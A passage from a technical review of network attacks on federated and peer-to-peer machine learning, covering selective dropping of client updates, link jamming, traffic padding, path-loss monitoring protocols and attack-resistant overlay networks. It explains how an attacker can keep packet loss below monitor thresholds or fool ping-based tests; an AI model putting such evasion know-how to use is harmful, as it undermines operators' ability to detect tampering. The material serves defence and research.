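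When the experiment was repeated on seven faster Nvidia computers, with up to 60% of the clients disconnected, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with similar data and 7.9 with uneven data. The 2.3-point drop may not mean much, because results seem to vary by a few points from run to run. Without any attack, these computers scored 2.9 points higher on uneven data than on similar data, the reverse of what one would expect.

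Sabo and colleagues also removed the two clients that held the most examples of certain classes. Overall accuracy fell by 3.6 points, but the two clients held 31% of all the training data, so some loss was likely whichever classes they held. They conclude that losing such clients is worse than losing the same amount of data at random, but report no random removal for comparison and no accuracy for the affected classes. The experiment therefore adds little to Severi and colleagues' evidence that an attacker can harm one class without harming the others.

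It does support their point about stealth. In a further test, when a client was forced offline, the server logged an ordinary dropout and raised no security alert.

*DisAgg* (2026) suggests setting the deadline to suit clients on 4G and treating those on 3G as dropouts, which shortens rounds but reduces accuracy somewhat. Under such a rule, an attacker could exclude a client with a good connection by slowing that connection to 3G speeds.

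The waiting rule thus largely determines what a network attacker can achieve. Selective dropping works well against a server that uses a deadline. It could also work against an asynchronous server if the attacker blocked the chosen clients completely, since the other clients would keep updating the model. Waiting for every client would expose the attack, but a single phone with a flat battery could then stop the training, so this rule is practical only for small groups of reliable machines.

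### Jamming peer-to-peer learning

Peer-to-peer learning has no central server that can wait for late updates. Each machine averages its model with those of its neighbours, and information spreads through the network over many rounds. An attacker can do the most damage by splitting the network into parts that no longer learn from each other.

*Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek, 2023) describes a simulation in which radio sensors learned to tell two kinds of signal apart while an attacker could jam about a quarter of the links. One method of choosing the links started from the minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose loss would split the network. A simpler method chose links to the sensors with the fewest neighbours and usually did about as much damage.

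The table gives the average accuracy across all sensors when the attacker had two jammers with limited range. Guessing would score 50%.

| Network layout | No jamming | Random jamming | Links chosen by minimum cut | All links jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 sensors | 94.9% | 93.0% | 76.8% | 72.0% |
| Line, 5 sensors | 88.2% | 88.2% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| Star, 9 sensors | 84.3% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 80.4% |
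| Ring, 16 sensors | 84.1% | 71.0% | 67.2% | 63.7% |
| Grid, 25 sensors | 85.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 66.5% |

Choosing carefully which links to jam made a large difference in the random, line and star layouts, but only a small one in the ring and the grid. In the line, the randomly placed jammers could not reach any links. In the star, strangely, jamming a few links did more harm than jamming all of them. Shi and colleagues do not explain this or say how much results varied between runs, so small differences in the table are not reliable.

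*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* gives results for a network of 100 vehicles that learn to recognise malicious messages. Average accuracy was 80.0% without an attack. Jamming the ten vehicles with the most accurate models reduced it to 79.8%, and jamming the top 50 reduced it to 74.1%. When every vehicle was jammed, each had to learn from its own data alone, and the average fell to 68.1%.

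An attacker would not normally know which vehicles have the best models, but might be able to see which have the most neighbours. Jamming the 25 best-connected vehicles reduced average accuracy to 76.5%, and jamming 70 reduced it to 69.0%. Targeting the vehicles with the most accurate models did no more harm, as jamming the top 70 of those left average accuracy at 71.9%. But the attacker had to jam a quarter of the network to lower the average by 3.5 points. The averages do not show whether jamming fewer vehicles could spoil the model for one kind of message.

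### Padding and dummy traffic

Padding adds meaningless data to messages so that they all appear the same size. Shuvo and colleagues tested it against FLINT by compressing updates where possible and then padding them to either 5 MB or 10 MB. FLINT still identified 79.8% of the samples correctly. Padding to 5 MB hid the convolutional networks completely, but padding to 10 MB left 85.2% of them identifiable. Neither size hid the recurrent networks at all. The defence increased the amount of data sent by between 14% and 89%.

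Padding hides the size of an update but not the timing of the training rounds. Studies of other kinds of traffic have found similar limits. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026), padding the messages between AI agents increased traffic by half, but a classifier trained on the padded messages still scored 0.99, compared with 0.167 for guessing. In *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023), a classifier was still about 70% accurate after padding added about 700% to a robot's traffic.

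To hide the timing of its traffic as well, a device can send packets of equal size at a constant rate, using dummy packets when it has no data to send. This works much better but can use far more bandwidth. In the robot study, sending on a fixed schedule cut the classifier's accuracy to 31% but used 478 times as much bandwidth. The increase would probably be smaller for federated learning. In Hayek and colleagues' 5G tests, communication took up about 27% of each round, so sending at the same average rate for the whole round would take nearly four times as much data. *NetShaper* (2023) offers a compromise that uses less bandwidth, in which the sending rate varies within limits that cap how much an observer can learn.

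Dummy traffic could also make selective dropping harder. If clients that were not picked for a round sent dummy updates, an attacker could not tell which clients had taken part and so could not score them. With ten of 60 clients picked per round, the clients would send six times as many updates. Dummy updates would not help against an attacker who already knew which clients held the target data.

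## Monitoring network paths for lost packets

Hiding training traffic from an attacker adds a lot of overhead, so a defender might instead try to detect when the traffic is lost. Path monitoring measures whether packets arrive intact and on time, and sometimes locates where on the path they disappear. Severi and colleagues judge path monitoring, among other network defences, generally ineffective against targeted dropping. However, good monitoring protocols can detect the loss of a single client's update, but only if they measure that client's traffic separately, and they cannot show whether an attacker caused the loss.

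### Fooling ping and traceroute

Network engineers often test a path with ping, which sends a small packet and times the reply, or with traceroute, which gets each router along the way to reply in turn. An attacker can recognise the test packets these tools send and let them through while dropping everything else, so a path that delivers no updates can look healthy.

*Path-Quality Monitoring in the Presence of Adversaries* (Goldberg, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) points out that internet providers have a commercial reason to treat test packets well, because doing so hides any discrimination against traffic they don't want, such as file sharing. Test packets can also get better treatment than data by accident. When two networks disagree about the maximum packet size, a router may drop large data packets but forward ping's small ones.

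If the receiver reports only how many packets arrived, an attacker can hide losses by replacing the real packets it drops with the same number of worthless ones. A monitor can use ordinary data packets as tests, but to be secure it must prevent the attacker from recognising which packets are tests and from forging acknowledgements or other reports.

### How ODSBR finds a faulty link

*ODSBR*, by Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues, describes a protocol for wireless networks in which devices relay one another's traffic without a base station. An attacker may control some of these devices and have their secret keys.

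To find a route, the sender floods the network with a signed request, and the destination floods a signed response back. Each device that passes on the response adds its name and signature, so the sender gets a complete list of the devices on the path. Every link has a weight, which is higher if the link has had problems before, and the protocol chooses the path with the lowest total weight.

The destination acknowledges every data packet. Each acknowledgement carries an authentication code, computed with a key that only the destination and the sender share. The sender counts how many of its recent packets went unacknowledged and registers a fault when the loss rate reaches a threshold. In their simulations, Awerbuch and colleagues used a window of 100 packets and a threshold of 10%, so ten unacknowledged packets counted as a fault.

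When the sender detects a fault, it starts a binary search along the path. On a path of eight links, it first asks the device in the middle to acknowledge packets, as the destination already does. If the middle device's acknowledgements arrive but the destination's do not, the problem is in the second half, and the sender also asks the device halfway along that half for acknowledgements. Each new fault halves the suspect stretch, from eight links to four, then two, then one.

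According to Awerbuch and colleagues, finding the faulty link on a path of n links takes log n faults. For eight links, that is three faults, or four counting the one that starts the search. At ten lost packets per fault, the sender would lose about 40 packets before it identified the link.

The attacker cannot avoid detection by dropping the requests for extra acknowledgements, because the data packets carry those requests. If the attacker alters the list of devices that should reply, the authentication codes no longer match, which points to one of its own links. It can stop dropping packets during the search, but then the data gets through.

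Once the sender identifies a faulty link, it doubles the link's weight, which makes the next route less likely to use it. The link can recover its old weight if enough packets get through. After 40 losses with a threshold of 10%, this takes 400 successful packets, or more if several links are suspected at once. This is meant to keep a temporary failure from cutting off a device permanently, and to stop an attacker from gaining by alternating between good and bad behaviour.

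Awerbuch and colleagues prove a limit on the total damage:

lost packets − ρ × delivered packets ≤ b × k × N × (log₂ n)²

Here ρ is the threshold, b is the number of lost packets that counts as a fault, k is the number of attackers among N devices, and n is the maximum path length. With ten attackers among 60 devices and paths of up to eight links, the right-hand side is 54,000 packets. Each simulation sent about 15,000 packets, so the guarantee is useful only over much longer periods.

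The simulated results were much better than the guarantee. With ten attackers among 50 honest devices that moved slowly or not at all, ODSBR delivered about 95% of packets, compared with about 70% for AODV, a standard routing protocol without this kind of monitoring. When the attackers also rushed their routing messages ahead of others' to get onto more paths, ODSBR still delivered over 90%, while AODV fell to about 40%. But the simulations did not test the binary search. The simulated version requested acknowledgements from every device on the path at once, which is simpler on short paths.

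### Why the protocol blames a link

ODSBR identifies the link where packets are being lost, but never which device is responsible. Suppose device 2 ignores everything it receives from device 1. The sender sees packets reach device 1 and go no further. It would see the same thing if device 1 were the attacker and pretended that device 2 had gone silent. Knowing the link is enough for the sender to choose a route that avoids it.

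The protocol also relies on several assumptions:

- Every device has a public key from a common authority, which lets the sender set up a secret key with any device on the path.
- The sender can choose the whole path, which is called source routing.
- At least one path to the destination is free of attackers.
- Links work in both directions, and the radios can withstand jamming.
- The sender and the destination are honest.

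The internet does not meet these conditions. A phone cannot choose its packets' path through a provider's network and has no keys for the routers there. ODSBR would better suit drones or vehicles that train a model together and relay one another's updates.

Path monitoring seems well suited to catching selective dropping in such a network. Each sender counts losses on its own routes, so a device can detect an attacker who drops only its updates as easily as one who drops everything. The simulations did not test this case, because the attackers dropped all the data that reached them.

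Like every monitor that looks only for lost or altered packets, ODSBR offers no protection against endpoint poisoning.

### A definition of secure monitoring

Goldberg and colleagues wanted to monitor an internet path without any help from the routers along it. They divided the traffic into intervals of T packets and counted a failure whenever a packet did not arrive unmodified before its interval ended. Their definition has three parameters: α, the loss rate that the monitor should tolerate; β, a higher rate that it must detect; and δ, the permitted chance of error. A protocol is secure if it meets two conditions:

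- If more than βT packets fail, it raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does.
- If nobody interferes and at most αT packets fail, it raises an alarm with probability at most δ.

In the main example, α is 0.5%, and β and δ are both 1%. If the loss rate is between α and β, the protocol may or may not raise an alarm.

The second condition applies only when there is no attacker, because an attacker can always cause a false alarm by destroying the receiver's reports. Goldberg and colleagues consider this acceptable, since a sender that repeatedly fails to get these reports has good reason to look for another path.

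No protocol can meet this definition without secret keys. If the receiver had no secret, the attacker could run the receiver's side of the protocol, drop every packet and tell the sender that they had arrived. The monitor therefore needs cryptography, but only the sender and receiver need to take part in the protocol.

### Sampling packets

In the basic sampling protocol, the sender and receiver share a secret key. Both hash each packet with the key to get a number that looks random to anyone without it. If the number falls below a cutoff, the packet is a probe, and the receiver acknowledges it with a tag that nobody else can compute. Probes look like other data packets, so an attacker who drops 1% of the traffic will drop about 1% of the probes.

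If a fraction p of packets are probes, the sender raises an alarm when more than pT√(αβ) of them remain unacknowledged. Goldberg (2009), in *Towards Securing Interdomain Routing on the Internet*, her doctoral thesis, proves that this protocol is secure if β is at most 4α and

pT > 3 ln(1/δ) / (√β − √α)²

When α is half of β and δ is 1%, the slightly better bound pT > 75/β applies. For β = 1%, the sender needs 7,500 probes per interval, however many packets the interval contains. If it contains 10 million, about one packet in 1,333 is a probe. A loss rate of 0.5% would remove about 38 probes and a rate of 1% would remove 75, so the protocol raises the alarm when more than 53 probes are lost.

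Goldberg and colleagues say that a full 5 Gbps link carries 10 million packets in 100 milliseconds. This appears to be a mistake, because at their average packet size of 3,000 bits it would take six seconds. The number of probes would stay the same, but the monitor would take longer to react. With six-second intervals, an error rate δ of 1% allows up to one false alarm every ten minutes on average. Reducing δ to one in a million would require three times as many probes.

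### Sketching packets

A sketch summarises all the packets in a short row of counters. For each packet, the sender's keyed hash picks one counter and adds either 1 or −1 to it. The receiver does the same with the packets that arrive. If every packet arrives, the two rows are identical. If some are missing, subtracting one row from the other leaves only the contributions of the missing packets. The protocol then computes

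V = d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²

where d₁ to d_N are the differences between the N pairs of counters. Two missing packets that fall on the same counter may cancel out or reinforce each other, but these effects balance on average, so V estimates the number of missing packets. Inserting fake packets only increases V on average. The sender raises an alarm when V exceeds 2αβT/(α + β), which is about 66,667 for 10 million packets in the example.

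An older kind of sketch changes every counter for each packet, which takes more work. For the example, it needs 214 counters, or about 400 bytes. The 2008 paper also included a theorem about the faster kind, which changes only one counter per packet, and Goldberg corrected this theorem in her thesis. The corrected version requires

N ≥ (24/ε²) ln(2/δ) and αT ≥ (3N/η²) ln(4N/δ)

where ε = (β − α)/(β + α) and η is a small number that depends on ε. In the example, ε is one third and η is about 0.026, so the sketch needs 1,145 counters and an interval of about 13 billion packets.

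A tighter version of the theorem in the thesis reduces the number of counters to 300, but still requires at least 12 billion packets, or two hours of traffic on the 5 Gbps link. (The same sentence also gives a minimum of one billion, which may be left over from the 2008 paper.) Goldberg believes the proof requires much longer intervals than the protocol needs. In her numerical experiments, 128 counters were enough for 10 million packets.

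The table compares the overhead for an interval of 10 million packets, with the same α, β and δ. Two of the sampling protocols suit a server with many clients, because the server doesn't need a separate key for each client. The server keeps a secret during the interval and reveals it afterwards, when an attacker can no longer use it.

| Protocol | Storage | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with a shared key | 90 KB at the sender | One acknowledgement per 1,333 packets |
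| Sampling, server receives | 840 KB at each client, none at the server | One acknowledgement per five packets |
| Sampling, server sends | 240 KB at each client, one counter per client at the server | A 12-byte tag on every packet |
| Older sketch | 400 bytes at each end | Two messages per interval |
| Faster sketch, from experiments | 208 bytes at each end | Two messages per interval |

The sketch has by far the lowest overhead, but it requires the server to share a key with each client and keep a sketch for each one. To save work, the server could monitor a random selection of clients in each interval and exchange dummy messages with the rest, so that an attacker could not tell which clients the server was monitoring.

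### Why locating the loss is harder

An alarm from these protocols means that packets are disappearing somewhere on the path, but finding out where requires help from the routers. In a chapter based on joint work with Boaz Barak and David Xiao, Goldberg proves how much help any secure method needs.

For the sender to locate a faulty link reliably, every router after the first must share secret information with the sender or with routers nearer the sender. Suppose a path runs through routers 1 to 5 and router 3 has no such secret. If an attacker at router 4 blocks the link from router 3, the sender should blame a link that touches router 4. But an attacker at router 2 can create the same evidence by cutting off router 3 and impersonating it, as if the link from router 3 to router 4 had failed. The sender should then blame a link that touches router 2. No link touches both router 2 and router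 4, so any answer is wrong in one of the two cases.

The routers may also have to do cryptographic work. Goldberg proves that if a protocol locates the cause of every lost packet, adds only a few messages per packet, and uses cryptographic hash functions in the standard way, then every router after the first must compute such functions.

She found an exception for protocols that respond only to a high loss rate, but it is impractical. Each router stores every packet and uses a one-time authentication code whose security does not depend on any computational problem being hard. Once the sender has located the attacker, it attributes all later problems to the same link.

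Even with keys, the sender can blame the wrong link. If it monitors each router separately and compares the results, an attacker close to the sender can work out which router sent each acknowledgement from how long it takes to arrive. The attacker can then drop only the acknowledgements from one innocent router, and the sender would blame a link near that router. One of Goldberg's protocols prevents this by having the receiver send all the acknowledgements, so that the attacker cannot tell them apart by their timing.

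These requirements are hard to meet on the internet. A typical path crosses about four providers, which may compete with one another and have little reason to manage keys for someone else's benefit. Core internet routers also have only about two nanoseconds to process each packet. Goldberg concludes that locating losses may be impractical for widespread use on the internet, although it could work in small, highly secure networks. Locating losses is also easier where one operator owns every switch, as in a data centre.

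Detection alone avoids this problem because it involves only the sender and the receiver. A model owner who controls the client app and the server could build detection into both without asking any provider. Severi and colleagues remark that the owner often does not control the network. This is a good objection to locating faults, but a weak one to detecting them.

### One missing update on a busy path

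Whether a monitor notices selective dropping depends on how much other traffic it counts. Internet packets commonly carry up to 1,460 bytes of data, so the 4 MB update of a million-parameter model fills about 2,740 packets. If all of them vanish from a link that carries 10 million packets per interval, the loss rate is

2,740 / 10,000,000 = 0.027%

This is far below the 1% threshold. Even if five clients' updates were lost in the same interval, the rate would be 0.14%. The attacker could remove 36 updates per interval without reaching 1%.

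A real attack could be even less visible. If the attacker blocks a TCP connection from the start, the client tries to connect a few times and then gives up, without sending any of the update's 2,740 packets.

If the monitor counts only the traffic of the ten clients in a round, losing one update means a loss rate of 10%. If it counts only the affected client's traffic, the loss rate is 100%. Goldberg and colleagues note that their protocols can measure a chosen subset of the traffic, for instance to detect a provider that discriminates against Skype. Severi and colleagues' claim therefore holds for a monitor that covers a whole busy link, but not for one that covers a single client's connection.

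Monitoring one client requires different settings. With β = 1%, the sampling protocol needs 7,500 probes, which is more than the update has packets. But a monitor doesn't need to detect a 1% loss to detect that an update is missing. With α = 25% and β = 50%, 150 probes, or about one packet in 18, are enough. In the version for a server that receives data, the client would store a 20-byte digest of each packet, or about 55 KB per update, and the server would store nothing.

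The bigger difficulty is that the alarm goes off at the sender, which is the client. A client can usually detect a failed upload without the alarm, because the server's encrypted confirmation never arrives. The model owner needs the warning, but the server can detect only that a client has not reported. If the attacker is blocking the connection, the client would have to wait until it joined another network to send a warning, or send it by a route that avoids the attacker.

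### Losing an update without losing many packets

An attacker who knows the loss threshold can drop packets at a rate just below it. Awerbuch and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold at random, but also argue that an attacker who drops so few packets has been "scared" into behaving mostly correctly. This is reasonable for random losses, since TCP resends the missing packets.

However, an attacker can choose which packets to drop. Suppose it lets through the whole update except for one packet, and drops that packet every time the client resends it. TCP waits longer after each failed attempt, so the client might try only ten times before the round closes. Ten losses among about 2,750 packets is a rate of 0.36%. This is too low to trigger an alarm in any of the examples above, yet the server never receives a complete update.

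The attacker can recognise the resent packet because the usual encryption for web traffic leaves TCP's sequence numbers readable. IPsec encrypts traffic at a lower level and can hide them. Goldberg notes that encrypting all traffic this way makes it much harder to single out packets, although their size and timing can still identify them. A simpler remedy is for the monitor to count completed updates instead of packets.

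### Attack or accident

Even a monitor that detects every missing update cannot determine whether an attack or an ordinary failure caused the loss. ODSBR treats the two alike, and Goldberg's definitions do not require a protocol to distinguish them, because an attacker can always imitate congestion. The model owner therefore needs to know how many updates go missing when nobody is attacking.

The best measurement is still the dropout rate of 6% to 10% that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2019. It came from a working system with about 10 million active devices a day rather than a controlled test. Google has since changed how it trains its keyboard models, so current rates may differ.

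Later papers often assume a dropout rate instead of measuring one. *LightSecAgg* (2021) tests rates of 10%, 30% and 50% and calls them realistic, citing Bonawitz and colleagues. The 10% rate comes from their measurements. For less reliable devices, *LightSecAgg* notes that only about 10,000 of the 10 million phones took part at once, but that figure is the number of phones training at a given time, not the number that dropped out after starting.

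*Keep It Simple* (2023) simulates client dropout to measure its effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell little until clients took part only about half the time. Below that, the loss depended on which client was missing. Cutting one client's participation from 50% to 25% reduced accuracy by almost 10%, while the same cut for either of two other clients reduced it by less than 5%. The total number of missing updates is therefore a poor predictor of lost accuracy.

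In Severi and colleagues' experiments, the attack on five of 60 clients removes 8.3% of the updates, close to the natural dropout rate. With ten clients per round, this attack alone would leave at least one update missing in 61% of rounds, and natural dropout of 8% would do so in 57%, so nobody could tell the two apart from a single round.

In a real system, though, the attack would add to natural dropout, which the experiments leave out. A dropout rate of 8% would rise to about 16%. The attacker watches for 30 rounds before blocking clients, so the server would have a normal period for comparison. After another 30 rounds, the increase would be nearly three times its standard error, so a careful model owner could probably see it. But a provider's outage or a faulty app update could cause a similar increase.

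Path monitoring can rule out some innocent explanations for a missing update. A phone with a flat battery sends no packets, so it does not cause packet loss. A missing update is suspicious if the client sent it and the packets disappeared. Bonawitz and colleagues do not say how many dropouts were caused by the network alone, so it is hard to estimate how many false alarms would remain. If the network alone caused 2% of uploads to fail, a round with 300 phones would produce about six false alarms.

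A record of which clients fail over time would be better evidence of an attack, and the training server can keep one without monitoring any packets.

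## Overlay networks that route around faults

A client whose upload keeps failing needs another route to the server, but ordinary internet routing does not let it choose one. The hosts in an overlay network relay messages for one another, so the client can send its update to a relay in a different network, and the relay can forward it to the server along a path that may avoid the attacker.

Overlay designs differ mainly in how much they trust the relays and the networks between them. The simplest designs assume that paths fail by accident and that every relay is honest, while the most cautious assume that an attacker already controls some relays and parts of the underlying internet.

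### Relaying around outages

*Resilient Overlay Networks* (Andersen, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2001) describes an overlay that recovers from failures faster than the internet's own routing, which can take several minutes. Each host tests its path to every other host about every 14 seconds with a small packet. If no reply comes within three seconds, the host sends up to three more in quick succession, and after four failures in a row it treats the path as down. The hosts share their measurements so that each can find a relay with working paths on both sides, and a single relay was nearly always enough.

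In a March 2001 test of the overlay between 12 sites, there were 32 cases in which a direct path lost more than 30% of its packets over half an hour, and the overlay kept losses below 30% in all of them. In a May test with 16 sites, it overcame only about 60% of complete outages. In almost all the others, a site had lost contact with every other site, so no relay could help. On average, the overlay took 18 seconds to detect a failure and route around it.

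Andersen and colleagues also flooded a link with junk traffic in a laboratory network. The overlay moved a file transfer to another path in about 13 seconds. Without the overlay, the transfer became extremely slow, and ordinary routing would not have changed the path because a few packets were still getting through. An attacker could exploit this weakness in ordinary routing to stall an update until its round closes. Google's keyboard rounds lasted two or three minutes, so recovery in 18 seconds would often leave enough time to send a small update.

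This overlay works only for small groups, because every host tests its path to every other. With 50 hosts, the most it was designed for, testing and sharing the results used about 33 kilobits per second at each host. A group of hospitals could run such an overlay, while phones would have to connect to a smaller set of relays. The members must also trust one another to forward traffic. Andersen and colleagues had not yet added cryptographic checks to keep outsiders from misusing the overlay.

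### Relays that are hard to cut off

An attacker outside an overlay can use false routing announcements to divert traffic between the overlay's relays. Apostolaki, Marti and colleagues (2018) designed *SABRE*, a relay network, to withstand this. They wanted to protect Bitcoin, whose participants must keep receiving new blocks of transactions, from an attacker who splits the network in two by diverting and dropping traffic.

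SABRE relies on careful relay placement. A network that learns of several routes to the same destination usually prefers one through a paying customer, then one through a peer (a network with which it exchanges traffic directly), and finally one through a provider that it has to pay. Apostolaki and colleagues place relays only in networks that have no customers and that peer with one another. A false announcement then cannot look better than the real route between two relays, and only another direct peer can make one that ties with it. An attacker that had to win five such ties to split the relay network, with an even chance in each, would succeed about 3% of the time.

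The designers cannot choose where the clients are, so they look for relay sites whose routes the clients' networks would prefer. Using a map of the internet's routes from May 2018, they calculated that with six relays, for 80% of Bitcoin clients, at least 96% of autonomous systems could not cut the client off from every relay. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) explains that a client needs only one working connection to a relay.

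More connections between the relays make the network harder to split, but they also restrict where the relays can be placed. With six relays in a loosely connected network, 90% of clients were safe from 92.5% of possible attackers. When every relay had to peer with every other, the share of attackers they were safe from fell to 89.5%.

A model owner could rent relays in such places without help from the clients' providers. Apostolaki and colleagues found more than 2,000 suitable networks, including large cloud providers and content delivery companies.

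However, relaying training updates is harder than relaying Bitcoin blocks, as SABRE does. Any relay can give a Bitcoin client the latest block, which is about 1 MB and the same for everyone. Each training client has a different update, which must reach a particular server, so the relays would need secure routes to the server as well as to each other. SABRE keeps the latest block ready at every relay. This method would work better for the model that the server sends out, since every client in a round receives the same one.

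### When members of the overlay are malicious

SABRE's operator controls all its relays, but in many peer-to-peer systems anyone can join and forward other members' messages. Castro, Druschel and colleagues (2002), in *Secure routing for structured peer-to-peer overlay networks*, studied systems in which each machine has a random number as its identifier. A message is addressed to a number and travels in steps towards the machine whose identifier is closest to it. In Pastry, one of these systems, each step usually reaches a machine whose identifier matches at least one more digit of the number, so a message crosses a network of 100,000 machines in about four steps.

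Every machine that handles the message must be honest for it to arrive. If a fraction f of the machines are malicious and the message takes h steps, the chance of success is about

(1 − f)ʰ

With 10% of 100,000 machines malicious, this gives 65%, so a small minority of malicious machines can stop a third of all messages.

An attacker who could choose its own identifiers could surround a victim and control all its contact with the overlay. Castro and colleagues therefore begin by having a trusted authority assign random identifiers and sign certificates that tie each one to a public key and an internet address. Charging for certificates makes it expensive to obtain many. At $20 each, an attacker would pay $2,000 to control 10% of a network of 1,000 machines, and $2 million to control 10% of a network of a million.

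Malicious machines can also spread false routing information. An honest machine passes on an entry that points to a malicious machine with probability f, whereas a malicious machine can do so every time. After one update, the share of bad entries is therefore at least

(1 − f) × f + f × 1

If 10% of the machines are malicious, the chance that an updated routing entry points to a malicious machine is 19%, and further updates push it higher. To prevent this, each machine keeps a second, constrained routing table. Each entry in it must be the machine whose identifier is closest to a specified number, so an attacker cannot simply insert machines of its choice. These routes are slower because they ignore how far apart the machines are on the internet, so the overlay uses them only when normal routing seems to have failed.

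Detecting a failure is difficult because a group of malicious machines can pretend to be the destination and its neighbours. In Castro and colleagues' test, the sender compares the gaps between machSine identifiers near the supposed destination with those near itself. If 30% of machines are malicious and work together, the gaps between their identifiers are on average 3.3 times as large as those between all identifiers. In simulations with 30% malicious machines, the test could be tuned so that false alarms and missed failures each occurred less than 0.1% of the time.

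An attacker can weaken the test by removing some of its own machines from the overlay, which widens the gaps near the sender. To keep missed failures at 0.1% under this attack, Castro and colleagues had to make the test much more sensitive. The test then gave a false alarm 12% of the time without the attack, and an attacker could raise that to 77%. A false alarm makes the sender switch to a method that uses more resources, but the message is not lost.

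That method is to send copies through different neighbours, for example 32 of them. With 25% of 100,000 machines malicious, each copy has only about a 22.7% chance of meeting honest machines all the way. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.227)³² = 99.97%

Castro and colleagues conclude that their techniques can tolerate up to 25% malicious machines, but they claim good performance only when the malicious share is small.

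In peer-to-peer learning, these techniques could support secure peer sampling, in which each machine chooses others to exchange models with and attackers cannot control the choice. An attacker who fills a machine's peer list with machines under the attacker's control can block all useful updates to and from that machine. Castro and colleagues reduce this risk by having a new machine consult several existing members, at least one of which is likely to be honest, before it accepts a list of neighbours.

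Their methods suit a large network of servers better than phones or a few hospitals. The methods assume fixed internet addresses and exclude machines behind home routers. The researchers say that no known way of assigning identifiers protects a very small overlay, so its members have to trust one another. Even with fair sampling, if a quarter of the network is malicious, about a quarter of a machine's peers could be too, and those peers could still send it models with hidden backdoors.

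### Separate paths

Sending many copies makes delivery more likely, but several copies might pass through the same malicious relay. A sender that knows the overlay's layout can choose node-disjoint paths, which have no relays in common. With k such paths, an attacker who controls k − 1 relays can block at most k − 1 copies, so at least one arrives. Avramopoulos, Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Highly Secure and Efficient Routing*, credit this approach to the network researcher Radia Perlman.

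They also point out that a network may have a working path but too few disjoint ones. Suppose every route passes through one honest relay in the middle. A message can get through if it avoids the malicious relays on either side, but every two paths share that middle relay.

Avramopoulos and colleagues propose sending one copy at a time instead. The sender specifies the route, and every relay on it waits for the destination's acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement does not arrive in time, a relay reports the next link as faulty. The sender then removes that link from its map and tries another route. This works as long as one good path exists, but each attempt takes time.

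Like ODSBR, their protocol requires secret keys shared with every device on the path. These keys are much easier to set up with an overlay's own relays than with internet routers.

### An overlay that expects intruders

Obenshain, Tantillo and colleagues (2016) combined several of these ideas in *Practical Intrusion-Tolerant Networks*. They assumed an attacker who can control both relays and parts of the underlying internet.

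An administrator gives every relay a signed map of the overlay, with a minimum routing weight for each link. Relays can report problems on their own links, but they cannot attract traffic by claiming that a link is better than the map allows. Each relay can also buy service from several internet providers, so a link between two relays survives if at least one combination of their providers still works.

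The sender can choose between two ways of sending copies:

- With k node-disjoint paths, the message survives k − 1 compromised relays anywhere in the overlay, as long as those paths do not also have broken links.
- With constrained flooding, relays forward the message across the whole overlay if necessary. It arrives if any path of honest relays and working links exists, which is the best that any method can do.

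Flooding makes it easy for a malicious sender to overload the overlay. Obenshain and colleagues therefore have each relay take turns between the active senders, or between sender-receiver pairs when delivery must be reliable. A sender cannot get a larger share by sending more messages or marking them all urgent. In one test, four compromised senders each tried to use a link's full capacity of 10 megabits per second (Mbps), but an honest sender using 1.6 Mbps lost no throughput.

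The overlay ran in 12 data centres in East Asia, North America and Europe, with 32 links limited to 10 Mbps each. For several months, it carried a commercial cloud network's monitoring messages alongside the normal monitoring system and delivered them as promptly as that system did. The mathematical guarantees apply only if the software implements the design correctly, and automated tests before the deployment found several bugs, including one that let a compromised relay crash an honest one with a false acknowledgement.

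These trials tested Obenshain and colleagues' 2016 overlay in practice, but running such an overlay takes money and expertise. Khan and Babay (2023) say in *Making Intrusion Tolerance Accessible* that these requirements have held back a related technology, which runs a service on several servers so that it keeps working even when some are compromised. Amy Babay also worked on the 2016 overlay.

### The cost of extra copies

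Updates can be much larger than monitoring messages. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 32 bits (four bytes) each, has an uncompressed update of 40 GB. Sending it along three disjoint paths means that the client uploads

10 billion × 4 bytes × 3 = 120 GB

in every round. At one gigabit per second, this takes 16 minutes instead of just over five.

The relays must then pass the copies on, often through several links. The table uses Obenshain and colleagues' figures for how many links each message crossed, counting all copies. They calculated the figures for separate paths and measured the figures for flooding while the network was busy. The last column applies these figures to a 40 GB update.

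| Method | Links crossed per message | Cost compared with one path | Total traffic for a 40 GB update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 1.9 | 1.0 | 76 GB |
| Two disjoint paths | 4.4 | 2.3 | 176 GB |
| Three disjoint paths | 6.6 | 3.5 | 264 GB |
| Flooding, reliable delivery | 16.3 | 8.7 | 652 GB |
| Flooding, fastest delivery | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1,432 GB |

Sending a message over three paths creates more than three times as much traffic as sending it over one, because the extra paths are longer. Reliable flooding creates less than half as much traffic as the fastest kind of flooding, because acknowledgements signal relays to stop forwarding a message.

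Obenshain and colleagues could use even the method that added the most traffic, because monitoring and control messages made up less than 0.1% of the cloud's traffic, and still less than 2% when multiplied by 19. In distributed training, however, the updates may make up most of the traffic.

The relays' speed is another limit. In a laboratory test that used encryption keys and signatures, one sender reached about 80 Mbps over two paths. At that speed, a 40 GB update would take over an hour, although more processors would help.

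The extra copies are much less of a problem for a small model. A phone sending a 4 MB update over three paths would upload 12 MB, which is practical on most home connections. Owners of large models can compress their updates, as Lidin and colleagues did in their training run over the internet.

They can also use erasure coding, which turns a file into pieces, only some of which are needed to rebuild it. For example, a client could turn a 40 GB update into three 20 GB pieces, any two of which are enough. Sending the pieces along separate paths would take 60 GB instead of the 120 GB needed for three full copies, but would protect against only one compromised relay instead of two.

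A client can save even more bandwidth by sending a second copy only if the server fails to acknowledge the first. Without an attack, this uses no more bandwidth than a normal upload. But a client that waits too long before resending may miss the round, so this works best with small updates or long deadlines.

### Getting a blocked update through

An overlay can defeat selective dropping if the attacker is in the middle of the path and the client can reach a relay without crossing the attacker's network. For example, if the attacker controls a network between the client's provider and the data centre, the client could send its update to a relay elsewhere, which would forward it by another route. The model owner could arrange this without controlling the networks in between.

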